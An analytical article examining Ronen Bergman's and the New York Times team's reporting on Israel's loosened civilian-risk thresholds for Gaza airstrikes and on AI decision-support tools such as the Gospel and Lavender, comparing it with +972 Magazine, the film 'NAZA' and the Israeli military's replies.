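# Ronen Bergman's reporting on AI target generation and loosened targeting rules in Gaza

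## Bergman's reporting and how an Israeli airstrike is approved

Ronen Bergman is an Israeli investigative journalist who covers intelligence agencies and the military. He is a staff writer for The New York Times Magazine, based in Tel Aviv, and the US news programme Democracy Now! also lists him as senior national security correspondent for the Israeli daily Yedioth Ahronoth. Since October 2023 he and his Times colleagues have covered the war that began when Hamas and other armed groups from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and a ground invasion. In September 2026 Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* put the dead in Gaza at more than 70,000. Some of the Times reporting covers how the Israeli military chose what to bomb, how many civilian deaths it was prepared to risk, and what part software played.

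### Targeted killing before the Gaza war

Before reporting on AI targeting in Gaza, Bergman wrote *Rise and Kill First* (2018), a history of Israel's targeted killings since the founding of the state. The book draws on hundreds of on-the-record interviews and thousands of files. Bergman told the NPR programme Fresh Air that only the prime minister could approve an assassination. Intelligence chiefs brought the officers who knew the case, almost all of them under 30, to argue for it in person.

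Israeli prime ministers accepted different levels of risk to bystanders depending on the place and the decade. In the early 1970s Golda Meir told the Mossad's head of special operations to call off a killing in Paris if it might harm any French civilian. Bergman said that Israel took less care in Beirut and Damascus, and that more civilians died there. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, Hamas commanders began to think that travelling with their wives and children would protect them, but Ariel Sharon and his ministers sometimes decided to strike anyway.

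Some officers resisted orders to attack. In October 1982 the Mossad reported that Yasser Arafat was aboard a cargo plane flying from Athens to Cairo, and the chief of staff ordered the air force to shoot it down. The air force commander doubted the identification and stalled while his F-15s had the plane in view. The passenger turned out to be Arafat's brother, a doctor travelling with 30 wounded children. In 2003 a junior officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, refused to supply information for a daytime strike on a Fatah office building in Gaza. Israel had previously bombed such buildings at night, when they were empty, but according to Bergman this order required that someone be inside, no matter who. The officer called the order manifestly illegal, and the army dismissed him without a trial.

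Those cases reached senior commanders or the prime minister one at a time. At the height of the drone campaign against the Second Intifada, Bergman said, Israel carried out up to four targeted killings a day. In the first five days of the Gaza war, the military bombed 2,687 targets, or more than 500 a day, according to army statements quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. The figures are not strictly comparable, since most of the 2,687 may have been buildings or launch sites, but no prime minister could hear the argument for each target. At that pace, lower-ranking officers make the decisions about civilian lives under standing orders. Bergman and his colleagues set out to find those orders.

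### The Times articles and their evidence

The staff of The Times won the 2024 Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting for coverage of the Hamas attack, Israel's intelligence failures and the military's response in Gaza. The winning work included two articles with Bergman's byline. On 13 October 2023, he and Patrick Kingsley reconstructed the attack from gunmen's head-camera footage, Hamas planning documents and interviews with Israeli officials. On 30 November 2023, he and Adam Goldman reported that Israel had obtained Hamas's battle plan, a document of about 40 pages code-named "Jericho Wall", more than a year before the attack, and that officials had dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities. Neither article is about bombing policy, but the military later cited the shock of the attack as its reason for changing its rules.

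*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, the central article, appeared on 26 December 2024. Bergman was one of several reporters on it, and the shared byline does not show who found what, so its findings should be attributed to the Times team. The main finding, as Reuters summarised it in *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, was that right after the attack, mid-ranking officers gained authority to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk.

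The team reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. More than 25 of them had helped choose targets or vet, approve or carry out strikes, as GDN Online also reported. Most spoke anonymously. The team also reconstructed individual strikes and used casualty data from Airwars, a London-based conflict monitor. Airwars describes its contribution in a notice with the same title as the article.

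A written order is good evidence of what commanders were allowed to do, from what date, and with whose approval, but it doesn't show how often they went to the limit. Its wording can also be ambiguous. "Up to 20" might be a permission, or it might mark the point at which a more senior officer has to decide. An officer who worked under the order can say how the people involved understood it, but sees only part of the process and may have reasons to slant the account. Bergman raised this problem when he told Fresh Air that intelligence officers and politicians are "masters of manipulation and disinformation". For the book, he dealt with it by checking many interviews against each other and against documents.

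Because the sources are anonymous, their accounts are hard to assess, however many there are. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2025) complained in a long reply to The Times that it could not examine the relevance, knowledge or credibility of people it could not identify. Readers cannot do so either, and have to trust that the reporters checked who these people were and where they served.

Reconstructed strikes and casualty counts can establish who died, where, and sometimes what kind of bomb hit the building. This evidence depends least on Israeli sources, but it cannot show how many deaths the commander expected, which is central to the legal question. A strike that killed 30 people may have followed an honest estimate of three, or an estimate of 30 that someone approved. Only the records or the people involved can show which happened, so the investigation is strongest where different kinds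 of evidence cover the same strike or order.

### The law and the steps of a strike

In its first statement on the investigation, in December 2024, the IDF said its directives require commanders to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions in every strike.

Under the rule of distinction, an army may aim attacks only at fighters and military objects. The IDF told the Guardian that it counts any member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, as a lawful target, along with anyone who takes a direct part in the fighting. On that reading, a fighter asleep at home is still a target, but his family and neighbours are civilians, so whether the army may bomb the house depends on the next rule.

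Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander expects is excessive relative to the concrete military advantage he expects. The law sets no ratio. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a rebuttal of an article about loosened Israeli rules, says the test is whether the commander judged reasonably in the circumstances of the time, and that no manual gives an acceptable number for each type of target. Ten expected civilian deaths might therefore be lawful when the target is directing rocket fire and unlawful when he is a junior recruit. A commander cannot substitute a number in an order for his own weighing of harm and advantage, and much of the argument over the Times investigation is about whether commanders did this in the first weeks of the war.

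Precautions are the steps a force takes to reduce civilian harm, such as checking the target again, choosing a smaller bomb, waiting for a quieter hour or warning the residents. The law requires those that are feasible, meaning practicable at the time. In its 2025 reply, the IDF says that it is not legally required to give a warning when the target might escape, and that the law never requires a "roof knock", a small munition dropped on a building to warn people to leave. The IDF concedes The Times's point that officers in certain phases of the war lacked the time or resources for some methods of estimating casualties, but says that measures that were not feasible were not legally required.

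An unnamed military official gave the clearest public account of the order of events in a strike, describing seven stages to the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS in *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official was rebutting a film and described how the procedure is supposed to run.

Analysts first gather intelligence and compare sources. They may use decision-support tools, software that sorts information or recommends options to the people who decide. The Gospel and Lavender are the two best-known Israeli examples. A different intelligence officer then verifies the material and decides whether to designate the person or place as a target. Vetted targets can stay in a target bank, a store of people and places already researched. An officer told Ynet, in *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes*, that the air force plans some strikes in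 minutes and others over years.

Next, planners outside the intelligence branch choose the munition, the timing and the intended effect. Their choices affect how many people are likely to die, so the estimate of civilian harm can change between the first intelligence file and the final plan. Sources told +972 Magazine in 2023 that files on most potential targets, including homes, already stated how many civilians an attack would probably kill. The estimate can be based on intelligence about the particular building or on much rougher data, such as phone use in the surrounding area.

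Israeli officers call this figure NAZA, from *nezek agavi*, the Hebrew for collateral damage. Columbia Journalism Review instead describes NAZA as the number of civilian deaths the army deems acceptable for a given strike. That describes a limit, which determines who, if anyone, may approve the strike, rather than an estimate of the harm it will do.

Military lawyers then review the plan and can attach conditions or send it back. An operational commander weighs the expected harm against the expected advantage and approves, restricts or rejects the strike. Under the regulations described in the IDF's 2025 reply, a higher estimate of harm can require approval from a more senior commander. Raising the threshold for senior approval therefore lets lower-ranking officers decide more strikes, even if the legal test stays the same. Defence officials told Ynet, in *Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected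 to protect civilians and hostages*, that every officer in the chain can object and that the process had disqualified hundreds of potential targets. They did not say how many targets had been proposed in total, so it is unclear how often proposals were rejected.

Before a strike, staff check fresh surveillance or intelligence and can still cancel it. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that the air force has in some cases diverted missiles already in flight because civilians appeared. After the strike, a separate unit assesses the result.

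The sequence also helps in judging witnesses, because an analyst at the start may remember a high estimate and never learn that planners later chose a smaller bomb. The military makes this objection to nearly all the testimony against it. The objection is weaker against the Times investigation, whose interviewees included people who approved and carried out strikes, than against reporting that relies only on intelligence staff.

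### Other investigations, the film and the military's reply

The Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported much of this first. Their November 2023 investigation drew on accounts from seven current and former members of the intelligence community, Palestinian testimony and official statements. It described looser limits on civilian deaths and introduced many readers to the Gospel. In April 2024 the two outlets published a second investigation, on Lavender, which Fortune (2024) described as a system for identifying people to assassinate. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the second investigation, spoke to six intelligence officers with first-hand experience of such tools, according to Common Dreams.

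The Times covered the technology again on 25 April 2025 in *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025), which reported on new AI tools that Israel had developed during the war. Bergman is not credited on that article.

Abraham and Rachel Szor then directed "NAZA", a documentary that opened at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026 and won the Special Jury Award, according to Israel National News' *IDF responds to Israeli film* (2026). The directors say in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, at night on Tel Aviv rooftops, and that most were intelligence officers. They call the mass killing of civilians premeditated and intentional, which goes well beyond what The Times concluded. They say they had already published some of the testimony in +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, so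 where the film and those articles agree, both may be relying on the same witness. Nobody outside the newsrooms can tell whether any of the soldiers also spoke to The Times.

The military rejected the film's allegations in a short statement the day after the premiere and published a point-by-point reply on 1 October 2026. It said it had no copy of the film and worked from press coverage, the directors' public statements and a representative's notes from a screening, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). It also said the directors had never put their allegations to it and had refused its request for a copy. The official who described the seven stages said all the interviewees had served in the first one. This is hard to reconcile with the directors' description of an officer who listened to families in their homes and then gave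 clearance to bomb them.

*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) lists the seven points of the military's reply. The military denied that it had ever approved a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians, that AI had ever selected targets on its own, and that it ignored the results of its strikes. It described Lavender as a database that assists analysts. The other three points, on the protection of civilians, fixed casualty allowances and areas under evacuation warnings, all concern the content of "binding IDF directives". Such denials can be accurate about the directives without establishing what a particular unit did in October 2023.

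## The orders that set how many civilians a strike could endanger

### The order of 7 October

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Israeli troops were still fighting Hamas gunmen inside Israel, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each airstrike. The order took effect immediately and covered strikes on even the lowest-ranking militants. The Times, which checked the orders with officers who knew their contents, reported that this one had no precedent in Israeli military history. A senior officer told the paper that the leadership believed Israel's existence was at stake and feared an invasion from Lebanon.

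In earlier wars against Hamas, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be harmed. Sometimes they could risk up to five civilians, and only rarely 10 or more, though the strikes sometimes killed far more. A report in the NZ Herald describes a steeper change. It cites Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, for a ratio of one civilian to one senior militant in 2014, and separately puts the figure in this war at about 15 civilians for a junior militant. Fortune, summarising +972 Magazine's reporting in April 2024, gave 15 or 20 for each junior operative. Both reports give limits that depend on the target's rank, while the Times team describes one limit for nearly all targets. The accounts agree that the number for a junior fighter rose to between 15 and 20.

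Israeli protocols have four levels of civilian risk. Level Zero forbids any risk to civilians, Level One allows up to five civilian deaths, Level Two up to 10 and Level Three up to 20. On 7 October, Level Three became the standard.

The range of targets also grew. Officers could drop one-ton bombs on small ammunition stores, rocket factories and tunnel entrances, which were often inside homes. They could attack every fighter in Hamas or in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller allied group, as well as lookouts, and money changers they suspected of handling Hamas's funds. Under the test the IDF gave the Guardian, a money changer who neither belongs to an armed group nor takes a direct part in the fighting is a civilian, and no casualty limit makes it lawful to target him. Officers needed a senior commander's approval only when the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or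 clinic, and commanders regularly gave it.

The same order made roof knocks optional. Before the war, the air force routinely used these warning munitions on buildings it believed held ammunition or tunnel entrances. After 7 October it rarely did, officers said. The higher limit probably made warnings easier to skip. Under a limit of zero or five, an officer might have had no way to reduce the expected harm enough except by warning people to leave. The Cipher Brief replies that most other law-abiding countries do not use such measures, so Israel was only giving up an unusually high standard. That is a fair answer to the charge that the law requires roof knocks, but it leaves open whether some other warning was feasible in a given strike.

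### The daily limit of 500

At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, the high command issued an order allowing strikes on military targets in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials told the Times team that this was a precaution to cap the number of daily strikes. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US military academy at West Point, said that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach.

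The arithmetic supports the officials' reading. If every strike had risked the full 20 civilians, 25 strikes would have reached the daily limit of 500, and the army was then reporting more than 500 targets a day. Even if many of those targets were empty, officers had to ration how many civilians they put at risk. Schmitt was worried about how people under pressure respond to a number, but the Times article gives no example of an officer who treated 500 as a goal.

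The high command removed the limit two days later. Officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal. The IDF pointed out in 2025 that the law of war does not limit the number or pace of lawful strikes. That is correct, because proportionality applies to each attack separately. But of the orders the Times team describes, only this limit restrained the combined effect of many separate decisions.

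### Strikes that endangered more than 100 people

Some approvals went far beyond Level Three. Four officers involved in target selection said that, for a handful of Hamas leaders, senior generals and sometimes political leaders occasionally permitted strikes that would each endanger more than 100 civilians. Three of the four said the targets included Ibrahim Biari, a senior commander whom Israel killed in late October 2023.

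In its 2025 reply, the IDF says it never authorised an attack expected to endanger more than 100 people if the attack "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander". It adds that it did attack senior figures operating with lower-ranking militants from essential military infrastructure, "despite the possibility of multiple casualties". The denial therefore does not cover a strike on a commander, his men and the tunnel beneath them, however many people it was expected to endanger. The two accounts conflict only if one of the strikes the officers described targeted only a single commander.

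### The limits after 5 November

On 5 November 2023, amid an international outcry over the bombing, the leadership halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. Officers now needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in such a strike. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than 10 civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 civilians or fewer, a far higher threshold than the pre-war norm.

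The military was also conserving ammunition from November 2023. It fired nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November, and fewer than 2,500 a month from February through May 2024. The new limits therefore cannot be the only explanation for any fall in civilian deaths over that period.

### One fighter and 12 civilians

Suppose a junior Hamas fighter is at home with 12 civilians, far from any school or clinic, and poses no immediate threat to Israeli troops. Before the war, officers would normally have waited until he was alone outside. Twelve civilians is above Level Two, and the military rarely set the limit that high for any target. The Times article does not say who could have made an exception.

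On the morning of 8 October, a mid-ranking officer could approve a strike expected to endanger 12 civilians without a roof knock. By midnight, those 12 would also have counted toward the day's limit of 500. After 5 November, the same officer needed special permission because the estimate exceeded 10. He could again decide alone if three of the civilians left or if a smaller bomb reduced the estimate to nine.

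On each date, the law also required the officer to judge whether 12 expected deaths were excessive for the advantage of killing one junior fighter. If he thought they were, he had to refuse, even with a limit of 20. The Cipher Brief likewise says that an attack may be disproportionate within the threshold or proportionate above it. The limit does not predict the death toll either. Despite the estimate of 12, the bomb might kill nobody, or 30 people if other families had moved in without the planners' knowledge. Gazan authorities later reported a few daily tolls above 500, but those reports do not show how far officers used their authority, because it was unclear how many of the dead were civilians or whether they had all died that day.

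### What the military has conceded and denied

Before the orders became public, Israeli security officials insisted that their standards of proportionality had not changed, according to *Under rules of war, proportionality in Gaza*, a December 2023 Times article syndicated in The San Juan Daily Star. But other Israeli officials told The Times anonymously that Israel was now hitting targets it would not have considered worth the risk to civilians in smaller conflicts, as Just Security noted.

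Both statements can be true, because an army that puts a higher value on killing a junior fighter can accept more civilian deaths without changing the test. The IDF made a similar argument in its 2025 reply, saying that the same rules produce different outcomes in different realities. The argument's weak point is that the legal test depends on the concrete advantage expected from the particular attack, and a larger war does not obviously make the death of one low-ranking fighter more valuable.

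In December 2024 the military acknowledged to The Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, and said that its methods had consistently been lawful. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* also reported the acknowledgement. In the statement on its website, the IDF (2024) said that its directives add restrictions to the law of war and do not replace it. The statement did not mention the limit of 20 or the daily limit of 500.

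A month later the IDF objected to the impression that it had given officers "a sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike". It said that a threshold determines which commander decides, and that the commander must still assess each strike. But it also said that it had adjusted its regulations after the attack to let tactical forces respond, and that it may move decisions between levels of command. The IDF thus conceded much of what the Times team reported. Whether the threshold is called a permission or a division of authority, setting it at 20 lets the mid-ranking officer in the example of the 12 civilians decide alone.

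During a later expansion of the fighting, an Israeli official told Ynet that the army was working with "unchanged rules of engagement". He may have meant that the latest offensive had brought no new change. If he meant unchanged since before the war, his statement contradicts the military's own admission that the rules had changed.

The 2026 film "NAZA" reopened the argument with a much larger number. One of its anonymous interviewees describes an on-screen neighbourhood map where soldiers could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) quotes him as saying that in one case "there was approval for 500". The military called this "completely false" and said that nobody could independently check his service or role. Colonel A., a fighter pilot and former air base commander, also rejected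 the claim in an interview, *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim* (Eichner, 2026).

The film and the Times team both give a figure of 500 civilians, but the film's interviewee is talking about one strike, while the order of 8 October covered all the strikes of a day. The military's denial of the interviewee's claim does not apply to the order, which officials had explained to The Times as a cap. The order does not support the interviewee's claim either, since 25 strikes at the ordinary maximum would add up to 500. The Times team reported approvals for endangering more than 100 civilians in a single strike, but nothing close to 500.

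In the Hebrew article *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט*, a senior military source told Ben Kimon (2026) that NAZA levels vary with the seniority of the approval and reach only a few dozen, never hundreds. This is consistent with the four levels, whose highest figure is 20, but harder to reconcile with the strikes that endangered more than 100 people. The source may have been describing the standard scale, not special approvals by generals or politicians. If he meant that no commander ever approved a higher figure, he contradicts the four officers who spoke to the Times team.

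On 1 October 2026 the military denied that binding directives had ever granted "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. Ben Kimon reported that the military cited the film's figures as examples, 20 for a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. A week earlier, an official had told i24NEWS that the interviewee had probably mistaken an authorisation threshold for permission to cause that many deaths. The Jerusalem Post came closer to confirming that such numbers exist, reporting that the IDF sometimes sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas target but never intends it to produce automatic approval.

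None of this contradicts the Times article, which says that officers had to find each strike proportionate and never calls the approval automatic. The disagreement is over whether "up to 20" was a level of civilian risk that officers could accept or only a limit on which strikes they could decide on themselves. The order's exact wording might settle this, but the Times paraphrases it and the military did not quote it in its replies.

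A dozen officers recalled that some colleagues became less strict about protocol after the attack. Five senior officers described the mood as "harbu darbu", Hebrew slang for attacking without restraint, although some commanders tried hard to keep standards up. Many intelligence officers were under pressure to produce targets. In these conditions, an officer could easily come to see any strike within the limit of his authority as acceptable.

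### Legal and government reactions

The fullest legal defence of the thresholds is the Cipher Brief article, which was also published by JINSA, a pro-Israel security think tank in Washington. The article accepts that Israel let tactical commanders approve attacks with higher expected civilian casualties than before, but calls this unremarkable for a campaign of this size. It describes the thresholds as a safeguard because they send riskier decisions to more experienced commanders. But raising the threshold from five to 20 removes that safeguard for every strike that falls between those numbers. The article also accuses The Times of implying that the thresholds were quotas. In the Times article, the word "quota" comes from Schmitt and refers only to the daily limit of 500, which the Cipher Brief article does not discuss.

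The Algemeiner's *Legally Blind* (2025) attacks the investigation more generally. It says that The Times acknowledged in a companion summary that Israel complied with the law, but still accused Israel of undermining its safeguards. The Times's main article presents compliance only as Israel's position. Even if The Times had acknowledged compliance, it would not have contradicted itself, since an army can weaken its safeguards and still comply with the law.

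JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) uses the order's limit of 20 civilians to argue that proportionality lies "completely in the eyes of the interpreter", and that an army can gain legal authority for deadly attacks simply by calling them proportionate. The article criticizes the law as much as Israel. If the proportionality test is as open to interpretation as JURIST says, the order is hard to condemn under it.

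Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* makes a firmer legal objection, based on precautions: a blanket authorisation to attack cannot be lawful if officers ignore intelligence on civilians that they could reasonably obtain. It cites an Israeli government commission on the 2002 attack that killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh and 14 bystanders. The commission concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put adequate resources into examining the expected harm. Just Security accepts that better intelligence may sometimes have been out of reach early in the war, but doubts that this was usually the case in a territory as small and closely watched as Gaza. On this argument, a strike expected to kill two people could be unlawful if nobody made a feasible check on who was inside.

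Robert Goldman, a specialist in the law of war and former UN human rights expert, criticised Israel's standards shortly before the Times investigation appeared. He said in The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) that Israel seemed to treat civilians in or near military targets as "voluntary human shields". Some lawyers give less weight to people who choose to shield a target, but a family asleep in an apartment has not made that choice.

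The closest thing to an official American judgement came in May 2024, before the orders were public. In a report to Congress, the Biden administration found it "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used US weapons in ways that violated the law of war or best practices for reducing civilian harm. Just Security's *Key Takeaways from Biden Administration Report on Israeli Use of US Weapons* notes that the administration avoided specific legal determinations and accepted Israel's assurances as "credible and reliable", so arms deliveries could continue. The finding covered Israeli conduct in general and did not address how many civilians an officer could put at risk.

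## What officers said about AI tools and human checks

### Why the air force ran short of targets

The order of 7 October let officers endanger up to 20 civilians to attack any Hamas or Islamic Jihad fighter, but the military still had to find the fighters. In earlier wars, officers worked through a target bank of hundreds of militants and locations. Eleven officers and officials told the Times team that the air force used up much of the bank within days, which put intelligence officers under intense pressure to find new targets.

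*Israel's Targeting AI*, a February 2024 commentary by Noah Sylvia for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes earlier shortages of targets. In 2019 Israel announced a targeting directorate, staffed by hundreds of soldiers and analysts, because its air force had run out of known targets after a few weeks in previous conflicts.

This time the army ran short of targets faster. Two days into the fighting, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told ministers that 1,500 targets had been struck from the air. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many, and Netanyahu told him to bring down buildings anyway. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes the exchange from a report in Yedioth Ahronoth. The exchange supports what the officers said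 about the target bank and shows that the pressure for more targets reached the top of the government.

Commanders divided the search for targets among units. A few elite units had time to look for small numbers of senior leaders, others looked for rocket launchers and ammunition stores, and one looked for civilians who provided financial services to militant groups. Most units, especially those in infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to build a much longer list, mainly by locating tens of thousands of low-ranking militants. Five officers said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, though the Times article does not give the number.

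Although a commander can still reject any proposed target, a daily quota for proposals puts pressure on the person who decides whether a suspect is really a militant, because every doubtful case he drops leaves him further from the number. A reservist whom the London Review of Books calls David described this happening when Sophia Goodfriend interviewed him for the magazine in 2024. She writes that his unit did passive surveillance until the war, when the army converted it into a targeting unit. The unit had lost many of its usual sources, because mobile service had failed and Hamas's fighters had got rid of their phones and gone into hiding. David said his commander wanted results to show the military leadership, "so they lowered their standards".

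### How officers found a target

Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times team that Israel had long kept databases, including one code-named Lavender, of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. Israel also controls Gaza's telephone networks, so officers could tap and track those phones. They listened to calls to locate the suspects, but there were too many calls to follow by hand.

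Units therefore turned to systems such as the Gospel, which automatically cross-referenced phone conversations, satellite images and mobile phone signals. Units used these systems in different ways. One common method was to compare a phone's location with its owner's home address. If the two roughly matched, the software flagged the phone and recorded the owner's calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to the calls to decide whether they had found a wanted militant, and some units used speech-to-text software to translate the conversations. Once officers were satisfied, they began planning an attack, such as a missile strike if the man seemed to be staying at home for the night.

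In this method, software narrowed down the calls and a soldier judged what they meant. A phone near its owner's address shows only that someone is probably at home with it. The suspicion that the owner is a militant comes from the database, and six officers said the databases sometimes included outdated information. The soldier who listened to the calls was therefore the main safeguard against an old or mistaken entry.

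Other accounts describe the Gospel's role somewhat differently. Sylvia, in the European Institute of the Mediterranean's yearbook (IEMed (2025)), says the Gospel helped profile fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender helped profile people. Goodfriend's sources said the Gospel is meant to determine where suspects live or store weapons. These descriptions overlap with the Times account, because finding a fighter at home also means choosing a house to bomb. The military has confirmed that the Gospel uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

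In *‘Lavender’*, the +972 Magazine and Local Call investigation, Abraham (2024) described another tool, "Where's Daddy?", which tracked people already marked as targets so that the air force could bomb them once they entered their family homes. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details.

*Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that officers in the film "NAZA" described an AI-assisted system that identified targets using data from thousands of hacked phones. They said the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, would be enough to trigger a strike. Those words reveal that a child is with the man and can help locate him, but they cannot establish that he is a fighter, so the strike would still depend on an earlier decision to list him as a target.

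### How much checking people did

At least eight officers told the Times team that verification varied from unit to unit. Some said they would confirm a person as a militant only if they overheard him speaking about his involvement in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. That safeguard works only if superiors can see what the analyst relied on and have time to review it.

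Suppose a Hamas fighter gave his phone to his brother two years ago, the brothers share a house, and nobody has updated the database. The phone matches the address, so the software flags it. If a soldier must hear the speaker mention his own role in the military wing before confirming him as a target, the soldier will probably never hear it, and the brother will not become a target. In a unit that treats the database listing as confirmation, the brother can become a target even though two people sign the file.

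The six intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham said the looser practice was widespread. According to them, the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, when the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The officers knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none at all.

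At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This figure does not estimate wrongful deaths, because the air force did not necessarily attack everyone on the list and later checks may have caught some of the errors. Confirming that the target was male would have caught few of them, because it could reveal that a woman was using the phone but could not identify a man who had nothing to do with Hamas.

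The Times investigation supports Abraham's finding that some units accepted a Lavender listing as proof, but not his sources' claim that almost the whole army did. It does not report how many units followed each practice, the 20-second checks, or the 10 percent error rate.

### What Lavender is

In December 2024 the Times team described Lavender as a database. In April 2025 Frenkel and Odenheimer, also in The Times, described it as an algorithm that the military trained on confirmed Hamas members to predict who else might be a member. Abraham had earlier called it an AI-based program that marks suspects for assassination.

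The military has consistently called Lavender a database. It told the Guardian, in a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and not a list of operatives eligible to attack. GPS Daily's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* questions how much this distinction matters, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of presumed Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets.

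Some of the best evidence on the technology comes from what Israeli officers said or wrote before the war. Human Rights Watch examined a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool, first used in Gaza in 2021, rates how likely people are to be associated with a militant group. Human Rights Watch believes it was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

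The tool used positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give an algorithm data about people the military already suspects and about many others whose status is unknown. The algorithm looks for characteristics the suspects share, then searches for them in everyone else. Lavender gives each person a score, according to Human Rights Watch, and officers set the threshold above which they can mark someone as a target. Lowering the threshold produces more names and usually more people who are wrongly included. An officer who sets it therefore affects thousands of cases before analysts review any of them.

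Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. The signs of suspicion he listed included sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. It is not known whether Lavender uses these signs. The war made at least one of them, changing addresses, much less reliable, because on 13 October 2023 the military ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes.

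The descriptions of Lavender as a database and as an algorithm are compatible. An algorithm can produce the scores and a database can store them with phone numbers and addresses, so an officer who only looks up names would see a database. The military's denials are harder to reconcile with these descriptions. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in April 2024 the military denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict who might be one. In September 2026, security officials told Ben Kimon that the military uses various algorithms to incriminate targets.

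Both statements could be true if the algorithms only gather evidence about people whom analysts already suspect. But the Unit 8200 officer described a tool for finding new suspects, and Frenkel and Odenheimer reported that the military used such predictions to help choose targets early in the war. On this point, the evidence against the military's 2024 denial is stronger than the evidence for it.

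### How independent the accounts are

The Times team credited +972 Magazine with earlier reporting on how some units treated a Lavender listing as confirmation. All the officers are anonymous, so some may have spoken to both outlets. Even if all six of Abraham's sources were among the 16 people who described the databases to The Times, ten other people gave the same account. The claim that some units treated a listing as confirmation is less secure, because The Times had only three sources for it and all three could be among Abraham's six.

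The film adds little independent support because, according to The Film Verdict, it builds on earlier investigations by +972 Magazine and its partners. Goodfriend's article adds more, since she spoke to intelligence veterans herself and says they confirmed wide use of Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy. She also mentions the 20-second checks, but attributes them to whistleblowers who spoke to other reporters, so her article is not a second source for that figure. The Unit 8200 presentation is independent of these witnesses, but it took place before the war, so it cannot show how carefully officers checked names in October 2023.

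On 29 December 2024, a reader named Hasnain complained on a personal website that The Times presented its findings as original although +972 Magazine had published them months earlier. He was partly right. Abraham's investigation appeared almost nine months before the Times article and had already described the reliance on Lavender and the much higher civilian limits for junior militants. But The Times used the words "not previously been reported" about the order of 7 October, and it linked to +972 Magazine's work when it discussed Lavender. Its own contribution was to date the orders, check them with officers who knew their contents and interview far more people.

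### The military's case for human control

The military told The Times that officers always verified what the automated systems produced, and that AI was only the starting point of a human-led process. Its spokesman Nadav Shoshani said in April 2024 that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every intelligence target. The security officials who spoke to Ben Kimon in 2026 likewise said that at least two people are involved even with the most advanced tools.

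This answers the claim that machines chose and attacked targets on their own, which neither the Times team nor Abraham made. Their sources said people approved the strikes but sometimes checked very little. Two people can sign a file even if the first looked at it for 20 seconds and the second assumed the first had done his job. To rebut the sources' account, the military would have to show how long the checks took in those weeks and how often officers rejected a name.

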